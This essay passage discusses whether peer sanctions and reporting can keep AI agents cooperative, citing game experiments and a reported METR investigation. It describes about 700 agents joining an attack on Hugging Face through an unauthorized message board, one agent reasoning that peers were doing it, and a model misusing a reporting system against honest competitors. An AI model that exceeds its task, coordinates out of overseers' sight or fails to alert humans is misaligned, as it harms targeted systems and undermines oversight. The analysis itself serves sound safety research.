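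Ye and Steinhardt's scores record which agents the mechanism removed, but they don't measure whether sanctions made the remaining agents cooperate more, as fear of punishment did with the students. Removing violators protects the other agents as well as deterrence does if it happens quickly, but it is less useful when a single violation does serious damage.

### From small games to deployed agents

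METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They were among some 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorized message board, and they made up the vast majority of those using it at the time. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but METR describes only one that refused to take part and found none that alerted a human. One agent that carried on said it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model.

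So most of the 500 or so agents that did not join were not refusing. Like companies that watch each other, agents running the same model do not decide independently. A situation that leads one of them to break a rule will probably lead many others to do the same, and those that hesitate may take the others' behaviour as permission. Among a thousand agents, there may therefore be either almost no defectors or several hundred, rather than the few scattered ones that a safety norm could survive.

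Peer enforcement also depends on agents reporting the violations they recognize. Ye and Steinhardt told their agents to report violations and gave them a way to do it. Agents without such instructions may notice that something is wrong and do nothing. A developer that wants agents to watch each other has to give them a channel to a person who will act and protect that channel from false reports.

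The percentages from these experiments are poor predictors of how often a model will cooperate in a company's computer network, because adding just a few numbers to a story can lower its cooperation by 15 points or more. In a company's network, a model may also work for days and have many more than two choices. The games fix what an agent can do, whereas agents in real systems may find options their developers did not intend. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate.

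Failures in these games are more informative than successes. Ye and Steinhardt showed that a model with unrelated bad training can use a reporting system against honest competitors, and designers have to allow for this even if it proves rare. A mediator that existed only in a prompt succeeded, which is a reason to build and test a real one, but it is much weaker evidence that a real one would work.

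It is especially uncertain whether fines would work on AI agents. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment lost money they could have taken home, but an agent will try to protect its tokens only if its training or instructions lead it to pursue them. However, an agent's operator can do things that no player in the experiment could. It can stop the agent, remove its access to other systems or retrain the model, and it can do this to every copy at once, as OpenAI partly did when it paused work on its most capable models.
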